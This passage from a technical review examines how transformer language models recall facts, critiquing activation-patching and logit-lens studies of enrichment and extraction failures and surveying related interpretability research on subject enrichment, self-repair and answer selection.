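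With its sign reversed, the June formula would make more sense for a different experiment, in which researchers insert a vector from the noisy run into the original one. One sentence in the June version describes the method that way, but the numbered steps describe the same three runs as in March. The March formula fits those steps, so the June formula is probably a mistake. Using it wouldn't change the pattern within a heatmap much, because the two formulas differ by a constant (here 2.5) for any one prompt and noise sample. But that constant depends on how much the noise affected the output, so it could distort a comparison between enrichment and extraction failures.

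The rule for choosing noise is also unclear. According to the main text of the June version, Yu and colleagues kept only noise that made the model prefer the right object, but they give the condition as y′ < 1. At y′ = 0.8 the wrong object is still more than twice as likely as the right one, so the condition should presumably be y′ < 0. Under a looser rule, found in the appendix and in the March version, any noise that lowers the log-ratio is kept. About 71% of samples lowered it, on average from 11.7 to 2.3. At 2.3 the wrong object is still about ten times as likely, so under the looser rule many of the "truthful" runs still favored the wrong object, though less strongly.

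### What the heatmaps show

In June, Yu and colleagues sorted the errors with the logit lens, then patched the MLP output at the subject's last token and the attention output at the prompt's last position in every layer. In their heatmaps, most of the vectors with large effects come from MLPs in the lower layers for enrichment failures and from attention in the upper layers for extraction failures.

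The location of these two sites is unsurprising, because the noise enters at the subject and the answer leaves at the last position, so vectors near either end are likely to matter. Causal tracing of correct answers also finds early MLPs and late attention. Wrong answers therefore seem to pass through the same components as right ones, which doesn't show that any of those components is broken. The useful evidence is that the balance between the two sites shifts with the type of error.

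In March, Yu and colleagues had also blamed the MLPs in the upper layers, which had large effects at the end of the prompt. The June version drops them from its account, but it reports no patching of MLPs at that position, so it gives no evidence against them. (Later studies of how late MLPs can suppress a right answer make this a significant omission.)

### Sorting by patching and sorting by the lens

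The two versions use the same two methods in opposite order. In March, Yu and colleagues first sorted each error by where patching had the most effect. They averaged the indirect effects in the upper half of the network at the last position and subtracted the average in the lower half at the subject's first token. They called the error early-site if the result was negative and late-site otherwise. They then used the lens to compare the groups.

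| | March 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Llama-2, GPT-J, GPT-2 XL | Llama-2, Pythia, GPT-J |
| Llama-2 errors examined | 6,097 | 25,478 |
| Sorting method | Patching | Logit lens |
| Llama-2 errors blamed on early layers | 31.9% | 22.1% |
| Llama-2 errors blamed on later layers | 68.1% | 77.9% |
| Circular comparison | Patching heatmaps | Lens curves for the MLPs |
| More independent comparison | Lens curves | Patching heatmaps |

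In March, Yu and colleagues defined early-site errors as those caused by early components, so the heatmaps for that group were bound to show this pattern. They tested the sorting with the lens, and the results supported it. As in the June curves, the lower MLPs added less of the right object only in the errors blamed on early layers. In June, they sorted the errors with the lens and used the heatmaps as the test.

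Even these tests partly depend on the lens rule used to sort the errors. Patching measures the wrong object's score minus the right object's. Suppose an early MLP output raises the wrong object's score by 1.5 in both an extraction failure and an enrichment failure. If it also raises the right object's score by 1.2 in the extraction failure but leaves it unchanged in the enrichment failure, the net effects are 0.3 and 1.5. This fivefold difference comes entirely from the right object's score. The lens rule identifies enrichment failures by how little the MLPs promote the right object, so some agreement between the methods is expected from the sorting alone. The link is only partial because later layers transform the MLP outputs before they reach the answer. The large effect of late attention in extraction failures doesn't follow from the sorting in this way, so it is better evidence.

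Another weakness of the March rule is that it has no margin and no category for unclear cases, so an error with average effects of 0.31 late and 0.30 early counts as late-site, just like one with effects of 3 late and 0 early. It also measures the early effect at the first token of the subject, where the model has not yet processed the rest of the name.

Neither version reports how often the two methods agree about individual errors. The shares for Llama-2 look similar, but even if both methods had sorted the same set of errors into these shares, they could have agreed on anywhere from 46% to 90% of cases. Two unrelated methods with these shares would agree on about 60%, because both put most errors in the same group.

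Three errors, including the one about mantecadas, appear with the same labels in both versions' lists of examples. But the March version attributes all three to GPT-2 XL, and the June version to Llama-2. Both models may have given the same odd answers, or the examples may have carried over between drafts. Either way, these examples can't show that the methods agree.

### How the two steps develop during training

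If fact recall has two separate steps, a model might learn them at different times. Yu and colleagues tested this in the March version with Pythia-1.4B, a 24-layer model whose developers saved 154 checkpoints during training. They used patching to sort the finished model's errors. Then they measured how strongly the MLPs in the lower 12 layers and the attention in the upper 12 layers pushed towards the right object at each of 32 evenly spaced checkpoints.

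Over roughly the first half of training, the lower MLPs learned to promote the right object for facts that the finished model got right, and they did much the same for late-site errors. For early-site errors, their average effect on the right object became negative. Upper-layer attention learned to promote the right object strongly only for facts that the finished model got right, and it began only after the lower MLPs had matured, at about the 70th checkpoint.

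This is some of the more interesting evidence for two steps, because the sorting rule does not determine which step develops first. The order fits a model that first learns what is associated with a name and later learns which association to use. It also suggests that late-site errors come from facts for which the first step developed normally but the second never developed.

However, the delay has a simpler explanation. Attention heads can only copy information that is already at the subject, so heads that could extract a fact early in training would still seem to do nothing until the MLPs supplied one. The curves therefore show when extraction starts to work, which may be later than when the heads learn to do it. A better test would patch a well-enriched subject vector into an early checkpoint and check whether its attention heads can extract the fact, although vectors from a later checkpoint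 might not be compatible.

The negative values for early-site errors are also hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues take them as a sign of missing knowledge, but a model that knows nothing about a subject should push neither towards nor away from the right object. Only differences between tokens' scores affect the model's probabilities, so a negative score means little unless other objects scored higher. The study covers one small model from one training run, and nobody seems to have repeated it on a larger one.

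### What the noise removes

If adding random noise makes a model rank "Atlanta" above "Paris" as Toulouse's twin city, the noise can't have supplied the missing knowledge, because it contains no facts about Toulouse. More likely, it stopped the model from identifying Toulouse, which removed a strong bias towards "Paris".

A log-ratio hides this difference. In the invented example, suppose the right object has a probability of 4% in the original run and the wrong one 29.6%. If the noise leaves the right object at 4% and cuts the wrong one to 2.4%, the log-ratio drops from 2.0 to −0.5. The right object is now more likely than the wrong one, even though its own probability hasn't changed. Putting back a vector from the original run then shows which part of the network raised the probability of the wrong object, but not whether that part lacked the right one.

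Noise can also turn a wrong answer into a right one by making the model guess. When the subject is unreadable, the model still has the rest of the prompt, and a common city is a sensible guess after "headquarters are in". Because a few popular objects answer many ParaRel prompts, some noise samples must "correct" an error by making the model output a popular answer that happens to be true.

In the June version, Yu and colleagues report that 86% of noise samples for enrichment failures and 45% for extraction failures did not make the model prefer the right object, averaged over three models. They suggest that in extraction failures the model has already retrieved the right object and is one step away from choosing it. But the noise enters before the early layers, so it should damage retrieval as well. A strong bias towards the wrong object, which disappears when noise obscures the subject's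 name, would explain the result at least as well. However, according to the appendix, only the first token of the subject received noise, so the remaining tokens in long names might still have allowed some retrieval.

These rates also affect the heatmaps. If Yu and colleagues kept only noise that made the model right, they would have needed about 18 attempts to collect ten usable samples for an extraction failure and about 71 for an enrichment failure. The enrichment heatmap would then describe only the one in seven samples that worked. Selecting runs with a low log-ratio also inflates the indirect effect in general, because restoring almost any original vector will tend to raise the log-ratio again. This inflation alone would not explain why different layers stand out for the two failure types, but it makes the effect sizes hard to trust.

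The noise may also have been very strong. In the March version, Yu and colleagues found that the usual amount, a standard deviation of about 0.15, often barely changed the log-ratio, so they raised it to 1. Meng and colleagues had used 0.025 for GPT-J, whose starting vectors are smaller. If Yu and colleagues also used 1 for GPT-J, their noise was 40 times as large as Meng and colleagues' noise. The June version gives the usual setting in a footnote and 1 in the appendix.

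### Noise versus swapped subjects

Instead of adding noise, researchers can replace the subject with a similar one, changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in", so that the model still reads ordinary text about a real place. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. When they restored five MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token, noise produced a clear peak in the effect around layer 16. Across the window sizes tested, this peak was two to five times as high as the one with swapped subjects.

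Noise may disrupt the network in ways that have nothing to do with the missing information. The evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads normally copy the right name, giving it 58% of their attention on average. After a swap of names, these heads kept the same pattern but attended to the other name. After noise, they split their attention between the two names, 26% to 21%. Restoring the outputs of the heads that guide these name-copying heads fully repaired the answer in the swapped prompts but only about half repaired it in the noisy ones.

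Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping subjects where possible, but they don't conclude that results from noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping gave a sharper peak than noise did. They tested only whether patching restores right answers, in models of up to 6 billion parameters. An experiment that relies on large and selected noise could still have the problem they describe, and Yu and colleagues report no check with swapped subjects.

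Yu and colleagues measured the answer as the log-ratio of two tokens' probabilities. This equals the difference between the tokens' logits, the measure Zhang and Nanda recommend, and it can detect components that work against an answer. Plain probability can miss them, because a probability already near zero can't fall much further. The choice of measure also affects attempts to locate facts. In the swapped prompts, the last subject token had 4.33 times the total effect of the middle subject tokens when Zhang and Nanda measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured logit difference. The importance that Meng and colleagues found for the last subject token is therefore partly due to the measure they used.

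Zhang and Nanda also tested restoring several layers together. The peak effect from a window of layers was typically at least 20% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects, so restoring a window can make a fact look more concentrated than it is. But restoring one layer at a time may entirely miss a fact spread over many layers.

### When other layers compensate

A small patching effect doesn't prove that a component is uninvolved. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They replaced the output of one attention layer at the last position with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer and partly made up for the loss, as layer 20 did when they replaced layer 18. Late MLPs also suppressed the model's top answer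 less than before.

Because of this self-repair, two measures of a layer's importance differed in most layers. McGrath and colleagues used the logit lens to measure the layer's own contribution to the answer's score, and they also measured how far the score fell when they replaced the layer's output. They expected the fall to be at least as large as the contribution, since the replacement might also damage later layers, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

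Self-repair could also distort a diagnosis. If a researcher removes the vector that caused an error, a backup may produce the same error. Late MLPs may also weaken the vector's effect when a researcher restores it in a noisy run, as Yu and colleagues did. McGrath and colleagues studied facts that the model answered correctly, so it is unknown how strongly self-repair preserves wrong answers.

Compensation also occurs without any intervention on the model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous one had added. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposed. The pattern was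 strongest in the first two-thirds of the network, where subject enrichment also takes place.

Patrawala and colleagues then changed the strength of one layer's contribution and found that the next layer adjusted its correction to match. In such a model, patching one early MLP therefore measures only the part of its effect that the next layer hasn't cancelled. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so the problem is less of a concern for the original causal tracing results. Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J were not tested, and it's unclear how far the finding applies to them.

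*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also questions whether intervention scores identify the right mechanism. It studies circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that researchers propose to explain a behaviour. The usual test keeps the circuit, replaces the signals from everything outside it, and checks whether the model's output stays the same. The paper compares pairs of same-sized circuits found by four automated methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit that scored better on this test was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts.

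They attribute this partly to the altered signals around the circuit. In 100 selected cases where the test persistently selected the wrong circuit, restoring some of the intact model's signals reversed the result in 96. The error rate also depended on the kind of replacement signals used. On a task about comparing years, the test gave the wrong result for 4.4% of pairs of artificially edited circuits when the replacement signals came from other prompts, but 53.4% when they were zeros.

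None of these tasks involved recalling facts, and Yu and colleagues ranked single vectors rather than circuits. The result is still relevant because strong noise moves a network further from its normal operating conditions than activations from other prompts do. A vector could score highly for its effect in a network disrupted by noise but matter less in the run where the model made the error.

### Controls for a sound diagnosis

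A better experiment would insert vectors from a correct run into the run that produced the error, to test directly what would have prevented it. For mantecadas, a researcher could take another food that the model correctly places in Spain, such as paella, and copy its early subject vector into the mantecadas prompt. If the model then answers "Spain", its later layers can extract that answer when the subject vector contains it. This would be evidence that enrichment failed, but not proof, because an unusually strong "Spain" signal might also overcome a fault in extraction. Inserting vectors from foods of other countries would show whether the answer follows the inserted fact or whether any disturbance produces "Spain".

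Extraction failures can be tested more neatly, without adding noise. A model may complete "Himalaya with Michael Palin was originally aired on" incorrectly but answer correctly with ParaRel's alternative wording, "premiered on". Both prompts begin with the subject, so the vectors at the subject's tokens are identical in the two runs. If one wording produces the right answer from those vectors, they can't be the reason the other wording fails. Patching between the two runs at later positions would then show where the runs diverge. The researcher would have to rule out a lucky guess, for example by checking that the successful wording doesn't produce "BBC" for programmes from other networks.

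If no suitable replacement subject exists, noise may be the only option. The analysis should then include every noise sample, whether or not the noise corrected the model's answer, and show the two objects' probabilities separately. It should also include the same heatmaps for correct answers and a sham test that restores a vector from an unrelated prompt. If the sham vector restores as much of the error as the real one, the effect has little to do with the subject.

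The search also has to cover the components that might be at fault, including late MLPs at the last position. Restoring single layers and then windows of layers would help distinguish a cause concentrated in one layer from one spread across several, and patching two sites together could reveal a backup. Finally, researchers should classify the same errors separately with the lens and the patching test, using an extra category for cases that neither method can settle. The number of errors on which the two methods disagree would show how far either label can be trusted for a single wrong answer.

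## How early layers load facts about the subject, and when they fall short

Loading a fact about a subject usually takes several early layers, and models differ in how much attention and the MLPs each contribute. So when the right object is missing from the subject's representation, there may be no single faulty part. The problem can also start in training, if the model never learned the fact or learned it in a form that the subject's name doesn't trigger.

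### Joining the pieces of a name

*Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, closely examines a single kind of fact, which sport an athlete plays. The team gave Pythia 2.8B prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", each preceded by one worked example about golf. They used about 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players, keeping only those for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

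Athletes suit this question because neither the first name nor the surname is usually enough to identify one. Many people are called Michael and many are called Jordan, so the model has to combine the two tokens before it can recall anything specific. In Pythia, attention in the first two layers (0 and 1) does this by copying the earlier tokens of the name to the last one. For two-token names, the result is close to the sum of one vector for the first name and another for the surname. At this stage, the athlete's sport is still hard to read from this vector.

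From layer 2 onwards, attention adds little at the name. When the team replaced all attention outputs in those layers with their averages, the sport was only slightly harder to read. The model also loaded the sport almost as well when it saw the name alone, without the preceding text. This supports the idea that enrichment happens automatically, whether or not the prompt is about sport.

### Looking up the attributes

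MLPs 2 to 6 turn the joined name into facts about the person. Adding up the two halves of a name can't do this, for a simple mathematical reason. Let r be any linear score for "plays basketball". If each name's vector is the sum of its two halves, then

r(Michael Jordan) + r(Tim Duncan) = r(Michael Duncan) + r(Tim Jordan)

Jordan and Duncan both played basketball, so both scores on the left should be high. But then at least one score on the right must be high too, even if no basketball player has that name. The model needs to respond to the combination of "Michael" and "Jordan", and the nonlinear function inside each MLP makes that possible.

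The team could read the sport from the last token of the name with about 90% accuracy by layer 6, and accuracy levelled off around layer 8. They built the readout from the model's output matrix and the weights of a layer 16 attention head that normally copies the sport to the end of the prompt. This is better evidence than a trained classifier would give, because it shows that the sport is in a form the model's later layers can use. Replacing everything from layer 16 onwards with the readout lowered accuracy only from 100% to 98%.

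A much smaller version of the network, without the earlier text or any attention after layer 1, still reached 85% accuracy by layer 6, compared with about a third for random guessing among the three sports. The team also notes that its filter could have included some athletes whose sport the model had only guessed.

### What single neurons explain

Google DeepMind's team tested and rejected the idea that a single neuron detects "Michael Jordan" and adds everything the model has stored about him. One might hope to find such a neuron if an MLP works like a memory.

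Researchers found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could recall, removed the neurons in MLPs 2 to 6 one at a time, and measured the effect on each fact. If the same neurons supplied every fact, a neuron that mattered for one should have mattered for the others. But the correlations between the effects on different facts were very low, except between the year the NBA drafted him and the year of one of his Olympic appearances. The MLPs also depended on one another, so they weren't just adding separate facts in parallel. Cutting the connections between them, especially those from MLP 2, made the model's predictions clearly worse.

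A third test measured how far each neuron responds to a full name beyond its response to the two halves:

excess = f(Michael Jordan) − f(Michael Smith) − f(Keith Jordan) + f(Keith Smith)

Here f is the neuron's activation. A neuron that only adds up the halves has an excess of 0. One that outputs 1 for "Michael Jordan" and 0 for the other three names has an excess of 1. The team then measured how much of each neuron's excess came from its own nonlinear function. The median share was about 23%, so the combination had mostly been recognised in earlier layers.

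They also ruled out a strict two-stage process, in which the first MLPs give each name an arbitrary code and later ones map the code to facts. Under that process, the sport would have been unreadable during the coding stage, but it became steadily easier to read from layer to layer, with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5. A looser version, in which the early layers do some of both, remains plausible and is hard to disprove.

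Some individual neurons are interpretable. One neuron in layer 5 is more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Replacing its output with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responds to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links".

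The team concludes that it mostly failed to explain the lookup neuron by neuron. Researchers therefore don't know where in the weights to check whether a fact about a company like Orica is missing. They have to infer that from the vectors the layers produce.

### Tracing one fact through the layers

Hochman and colleagues asked which layers must process a subject before the model can give one particular answer. They used LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). Their main example is the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should complete with "German".

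The first operation, lock, finds where the necessary processing ends. The researchers take the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after some layer and copy them into every higher layer, so no later layer can add anything at the name. The rest of the prompt runs as usual. If they lock the vectors too early, the model produces a generic word such as "The". The sufficient layer is the lowest layer at which the model still answers "German", layer 9 in their illustration.

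The second operation, isolate, tests which of the layers up to that point are necessary. It uses vectors from a matching prompt about Bill Gates, for which the answer is "English". The researchers pass Merkel's vectors only through a chosen set of layers and insert Gates's vectors at the layers in between. If the model still answers "German", the layers they left out weren't needed. The search goes like this:

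1. Send Merkel's starting vectors straight to layer 5. The model answers "English", so this skips too much.
2. Send them to layer 4 instead. The model answers "German", so layer 4 joins the path.
3. Send the output of layer 4 as far ahead as possible. A jump to layer 8 works, so layer 8 joins the path.
4. Continue until locking the vectors after the newest layer gives "German".

The result is a minimal path, a set of layers that together are enough to produce the answer. The researchers then looked for alternatives by repeating the search but letting the path end anywhere in the network.

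| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean sufficient layer | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Mean path length, counting the starting vectors as one step | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Mean sufficient layer of the alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Mean length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |

Most facts therefore need several layers. Loading usually finishes in the first quarter of the network, though for some facts it continues to layer 15 or even 20. Hochman and colleagues emphasise that the paths skip layers, but this is truer of Qwen3 than of LLaMA, where two thirds of the main paths skip nothing and the average path skips only 0.7 layers. A typical fact in LLaMA still uses roughly the first five or six layers, in order.

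Most of the prompts name the relation before the subject, so the sufficient layer shows how early the one requested attribute is ready. Enrichment as a whole may finish later. The researchers found no strong effect of word order, but few of their prompts put the subject first.

The model doesn't seem to need an explicit stage that identifies the subject ("this is Angela Merkel") before it recalls facts about them. Hochman and colleagues looked for such a stage with Patchscopes, a method that copies an internal vector into a different prompt and checks what the model writes. They copied vectors from the end of each name into a prompt that lists names with short descriptions, to see whether the model would write out the full name. This worked for some layer on the main path in only 12.9% of cases for LLaMA and 9.1% for Qwen3. The identity could still be present in a form that Patchscopes can't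 detect.

The alternative paths show that deeper layers can also load most of these facts. In about a third of the prompts, the researchers could join the start of one path to the end of another and still get the right answer. But they don't know whether a model ever uses these paths when nobody interferes with it. How deep the alternative paths run also depends on the method. When the researchers stopped inserting Gates's vectors into the skipped layers, the paths ended at layers 17.73 and 20.87 on average, although their lengths changed little.

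### When the finished vector is not enough

The vector at the sufficient layer is important. When Hochman and colleagues let the model build it and then overwrote it with the other subject's vector in all later layers, the model lost the right answer more than 99% of the time.

The finished vector often wasn't enough by itself. When the researchers supplied it to all the later layers but used the other subject's vectors in all the earlier ones, LLaMA failed on 44.5% of facts and Qwen3 on 56.05%. This seems to happen because attention starts copying information from the subject to later positions before the subject's vector is complete. In half of LLaMA's main paths and 63.8% of Qwen3's, at least one layer had to both transform the subject's vector and pass correct information to later positions in the prompt. In about 15% of all paths, this happened as early as layer 0, where the specific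 fact has presumably not loaded yet.

Interference may account for some of these failures. If the early layers hold Gates's vectors, later positions receive facts about Gates, which could compete with "German". Hochman and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this conflict by putting Merkel's finished vector into every layer. LLaMA then failed on 37% of facts and Qwen3 on 62.65%. The problem with this test is that early layers don't normally receive a vector that later layers have already processed.

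These results make it harder to attribute an error to one range of layers. If the right object is present in the finished subject vector and the model still answers wrongly, this would be an extraction failure under Yu and colleagues' account, but the cause could be something the early layers failed to send along the prompt. The opposite mistake is also possible, because their sorting rule scores each MLP output separately and so could miss a fact that builds up from several small contributions, none of which puts the object in the top 1%.

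If the model needs five layers to load "German", a fault in any one of them could keep it from loading, and the fault might be in how the model prepares the name rather than in the stored fact. It is reasonable to say that enrichment normally happens in the early layers, but that doesn't identify which part to repair.

All of this evidence comes from correct, single-token answers. Nobody has shown that wrong answers come from incomplete paths. Testing this would require changing the method, because it is designed to find layers that preserve a correct answer, which is missing when the model gets the fact wrong.

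### Attention or MLPs?

The team that studied Pythia found that attention joins the name and MLPs look up the facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* tests how well this division holds across 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 correctly answered prompts in each evaluation. It compares three interventions at the subject's last token:

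- Restoration is the causal tracing that Meng and colleagues used, applied to attention and MLP outputs.
- Severing holds one component at its noisy value during a restoration, to see how much of the recovery disappears.
- Knockout repeats the test by Geva and colleagues, zeroing attention or MLP outputs (here across five layers) and counting the subject-related words that remain.

Restoration points to early MLPs in most GPT and LLaMA models and to early attention in Qwen-based ones. The severing test disagrees. The paper severed the layer where each component's effect was most concentrated, and the recovery fell by these amounts:

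| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, MLPs matter most in all four models, and attention matters even less in the two Qwen-based models than in GPT-2 XL. The researchers argue that information can flow around a severed attention layer, and they consider the knockout test more reliable. In that test, removing early attention greatly reduced the subject-related words in the Qwen-based models, which supports the restoration result.

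The three results may be compatible. Early attention in Qwen models may prepare the subject's name, which the MLPs then use to look up the facts. If so, restoring clean attention would give the MLPs a readable name, and the answer would recover. Severing the MLPs would stop the lookup. Severing attention would do little, because the restored vector already contains the name. Knocking attention out from the start, however, would leave the MLPs with an incomplete name. On this reading, attention is essential in Qwen models, but the tests don't show that it stores the facts.

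The paper has some evidence against this. If attention mattered only for joining the tokens of a name, its importance should disappear for one-token subjects. The researchers repeated the restoration test on 100 such subjects, and early attention still stood out in the Qwen-based models. But a head can also attend to the token it is working on, so the restored attention output could carry a clean copy of the name even when the subject is one token. Repeating the severing test on these subjects would help settle this.

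The family pattern has exceptions. Early attention also contributes a lot in GPT-2 Large, and the knockout test points to attention in LLaMA-3.2-3B. Results were inconsistent for one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further. The paper finds no single design choice that explains the differences. LLaMA and Qwen differ even though they use the same type of attention, and neither the size of the MLPs nor the number of heads predicts which component matters most. DeepSeek's models generally resemble the Qwen or LLaMA models they started from, so later training seems to leave the pattern mostly intact.

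If early attention in a Qwen model fails to prepare the subject's name, the MLP outputs will appear to lack a fact about the subject even when the MLPs store it.

### Facts that the name does not trigger

Even if every layer works normally, the subject's vector can lack a fact because of how the model learned it. Real training data makes this hard to study because nobody can be sure which sentences the model learned a given fact from. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided the problem by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people.

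Each biography has six sentences, giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and city of work. For example, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, studied at MIT and worked for Meta Platforms. After training a model on everyone's biography, Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned it on questions about half the people, then tested it on questions about the other half.

When each person had a single biography with the sentences in a fixed order, the model memorised the text almost perfectly. It predicted the first token of each attribute with more than 99% accuracy. Yet it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, and these always came straight after the name. A larger model, with 682 million parameters, also failed after reading every biography 1,350 times. More varied text made an enormous difference:

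| Training text for each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One wording, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One wording, shuffled once | 4.4% |
| One wording, in five shuffled orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| Five wordings, shuffled | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li then checked what the model had associated with each name by training a simple classifier to predict a person's attributes from the model's final-layer vectors at different points in the biography. With one fixed biography, the classifier's accuracy for the employer stayed at about 2%, close to the 1.5% it would have scored by guessing the most common answer, until just before the employer appeared in the text, where it jumped to almost 100%. With five shuffled biographies, the classifier was almost always right as soon as the model had read the name.

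So the first model had learned something closer to "a person born on October 2, 1996 who studied communications at MIT works for Meta" than to "Anya Briar Forger works for Meta". It had encoded the fact and could recite it in the right context, but her name alone didn't trigger it. Failing to recall her employer would therefore be classed as an enrichment failure.

The classifier used the last layer, a word or two after the name, so the experiment doesn't show what the early layers had loaded at the name itself. The training was also very artificial, whereas in real text people describe a well-known company in thousands of ways, which should attach the facts to its name. The problem probably matters more for obscure subjects, whose facts may appear in one text that many websites copy.

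A model's accuracy on one subject also depends on the text it sees about others. When some people had varied biographies, accuracy rose for people who had only one. Mixing questions about half the people into the original training raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even with a single biography each. Ordinary web text contains both varied descriptions and questions, so a model trained on it should have less trouble than the worst case suggests.

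### Facts that the model never learned

The simpler explanation for a missing fact is that training never stored it in the weights. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) adapted the invented biographies to track how an eight-layer model with 44 million parameters stores facts during training. They varied the wording throughout so that the model could attach facts to names.

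It learned in three stages. First it picked up general statistics, such as how common each birthplace is. Then its performance stayed flat for a long time, at the level of a model that knows nothing about any individual. The best possible loss for such a model is the entropy of the attribute's distribution:

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

If there were 100 equally common birthplaces, for example, H would be log 100, or about 4.6. The loss fell below this level only in the last stage, as the model began to connect people with their own attributes. The length of the flat stage grew almost in proportion to the number of people, which suggests that the model needs several exposures to each person before it can learn facts about them.

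When some people appear more often than others in the training data, the flat stage gets shorter, but the model takes longest to learn facts about the rarest people. If training ends before the model learns those facts, it won't have them.

The attention patterns needed for recall seem to form during the flat stage. Zucchet and colleagues saved one model's attention patterns at several points in training and imposed them on a new model trained from scratch. With patterns from after the flat stage, the new model skipped that stage. This fits the simpler explanation of Yu and colleagues' training curves, that the attention heads are ready before the MLPs supply anything to copy. However, the two studies used very different models and data.

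A model can predict an answer confidently even when it never learned the fact. As soon as the model began to learn about individuals, it also made confident wrong predictions about people it had never seen, though with less confidence than for familiar people. This is consistent with errors such as answering "Japan" for mantecadas, a Spanish pastry. In an enrichment failure, the model can still strongly favor a wrong object, so a strong answer doesn't show that it loaded anything true.

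### Rare facts without attention

If missing knowledge causes many errors, changing how a model moves information between positions shouldn't help much with the rarest facts. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) tested this in *From Architecture to Output* by comparing Pythia, which uses attention, with Mamba, which instead uses a running memory called a state space. Both model families were trained on the Pile and split text into the same tokens.

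The 2.8-billion-parameter versions of Pythia and Mamba each answered only three of 200 questions correctly on SimpleQA, a benchmark of obscure facts. That is too few correct answers to show whether attention helps with rare facts. Both models made factual errors on 182 of the same questions, but this overlap isn't informative either. Pythia made 187 errors and Mamba made 195, so we would expect an overlap of about 187 × 195 / 200 ≈ 182 even if their errors were unrelated.

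A more informative comparison used 111 easier facts, mostly capitals, currencies, chemical symbols and the creators of famous works. Pythia answered 95 correctly and Mamba 103. A model without attention can therefore recall common facts at least as well as a similar transformer, although the two families also differ in other ways. The three-step account describes how transformers recall facts, and other architectures may do so differently.

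In a second study, Sadi and colleagues examined 111 answers in which three newer models, including GPT-OSS-120B, stated a wrong fact and then built further claims on it. When the researchers asked for each fact separately, the models got only two right. The researchers conclude that the first error came from missing knowledge, which is probably often true for such obscure questions. But a wrong answer to a direct question doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing. Allen-Zhu and Li's model failed most such questions about people whose biographies it could recite almost word for word.

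## How later layers pick the answer, and how the right one loses

At the last position of the prompt, many of a transformer's attention heads and MLPs each change the scores of the candidate words, and the word with the highest total becomes the answer. The right object can therefore be outscored even when the early layers have loaded it. Attention heads may raise a rival's score more, or MLPs near the end of the network may bring the right object's score back down. Studies disagree about which matters more, partly because they measured different components.

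### Partial signals that add up

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied how Pythia-2.8B completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations and kept only facts for which the right answer was among the model's ten most probable tokens, where it usually ranked first.

Their method applies the logit lens to parts of a single attention head. A head's output is a weighted sum over token positions, so its effect on the score of any token t is a sum too (leaving out some rescaling):

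effect on t = Σ α(k) · (e_t · W x(k))

Here x(k) is the vector at position k, α(k) is the attention weight the head gives that position, W stands for the head's matrices, and e_t is the token's vector in the output matrix. Adding up the subject terms and the relation terms separately shows how much of a head's support for "Italy" came from "The Colosseum" and how much from "is in the country of".

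Four kinds of component supported the right answer:

- Subject heads get their signal almost entirely from the subject. They raise words linked to it, such as "Italy" and "Rome" for the Colosseum.
- Relation heads get theirs almost entirely from the relation. They raise many words of the right type, such as countries, whatever the subject is.
- Mixed heads draw on both.
- MLPs at the last position also raise many words of the right type, without favouring the right one.

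Chughtai and colleagues averaged each head's contributions over prompts with the same relation. They called it a subject head if the subject contributed more than ten times as much as the relation, and a relation head if the reverse was true. They acknowledge these boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. Over the whole dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These shares leave out several components that lowered the answer's score.

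One mixed head in layer 22 shows how the addition works. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the relation's words gave "games" a score of 1.08 and "basketball" 1.03. The name added 0.40 to "basketball" and less to "games", so "basketball" had the higher total, 1.43 to 1.35.

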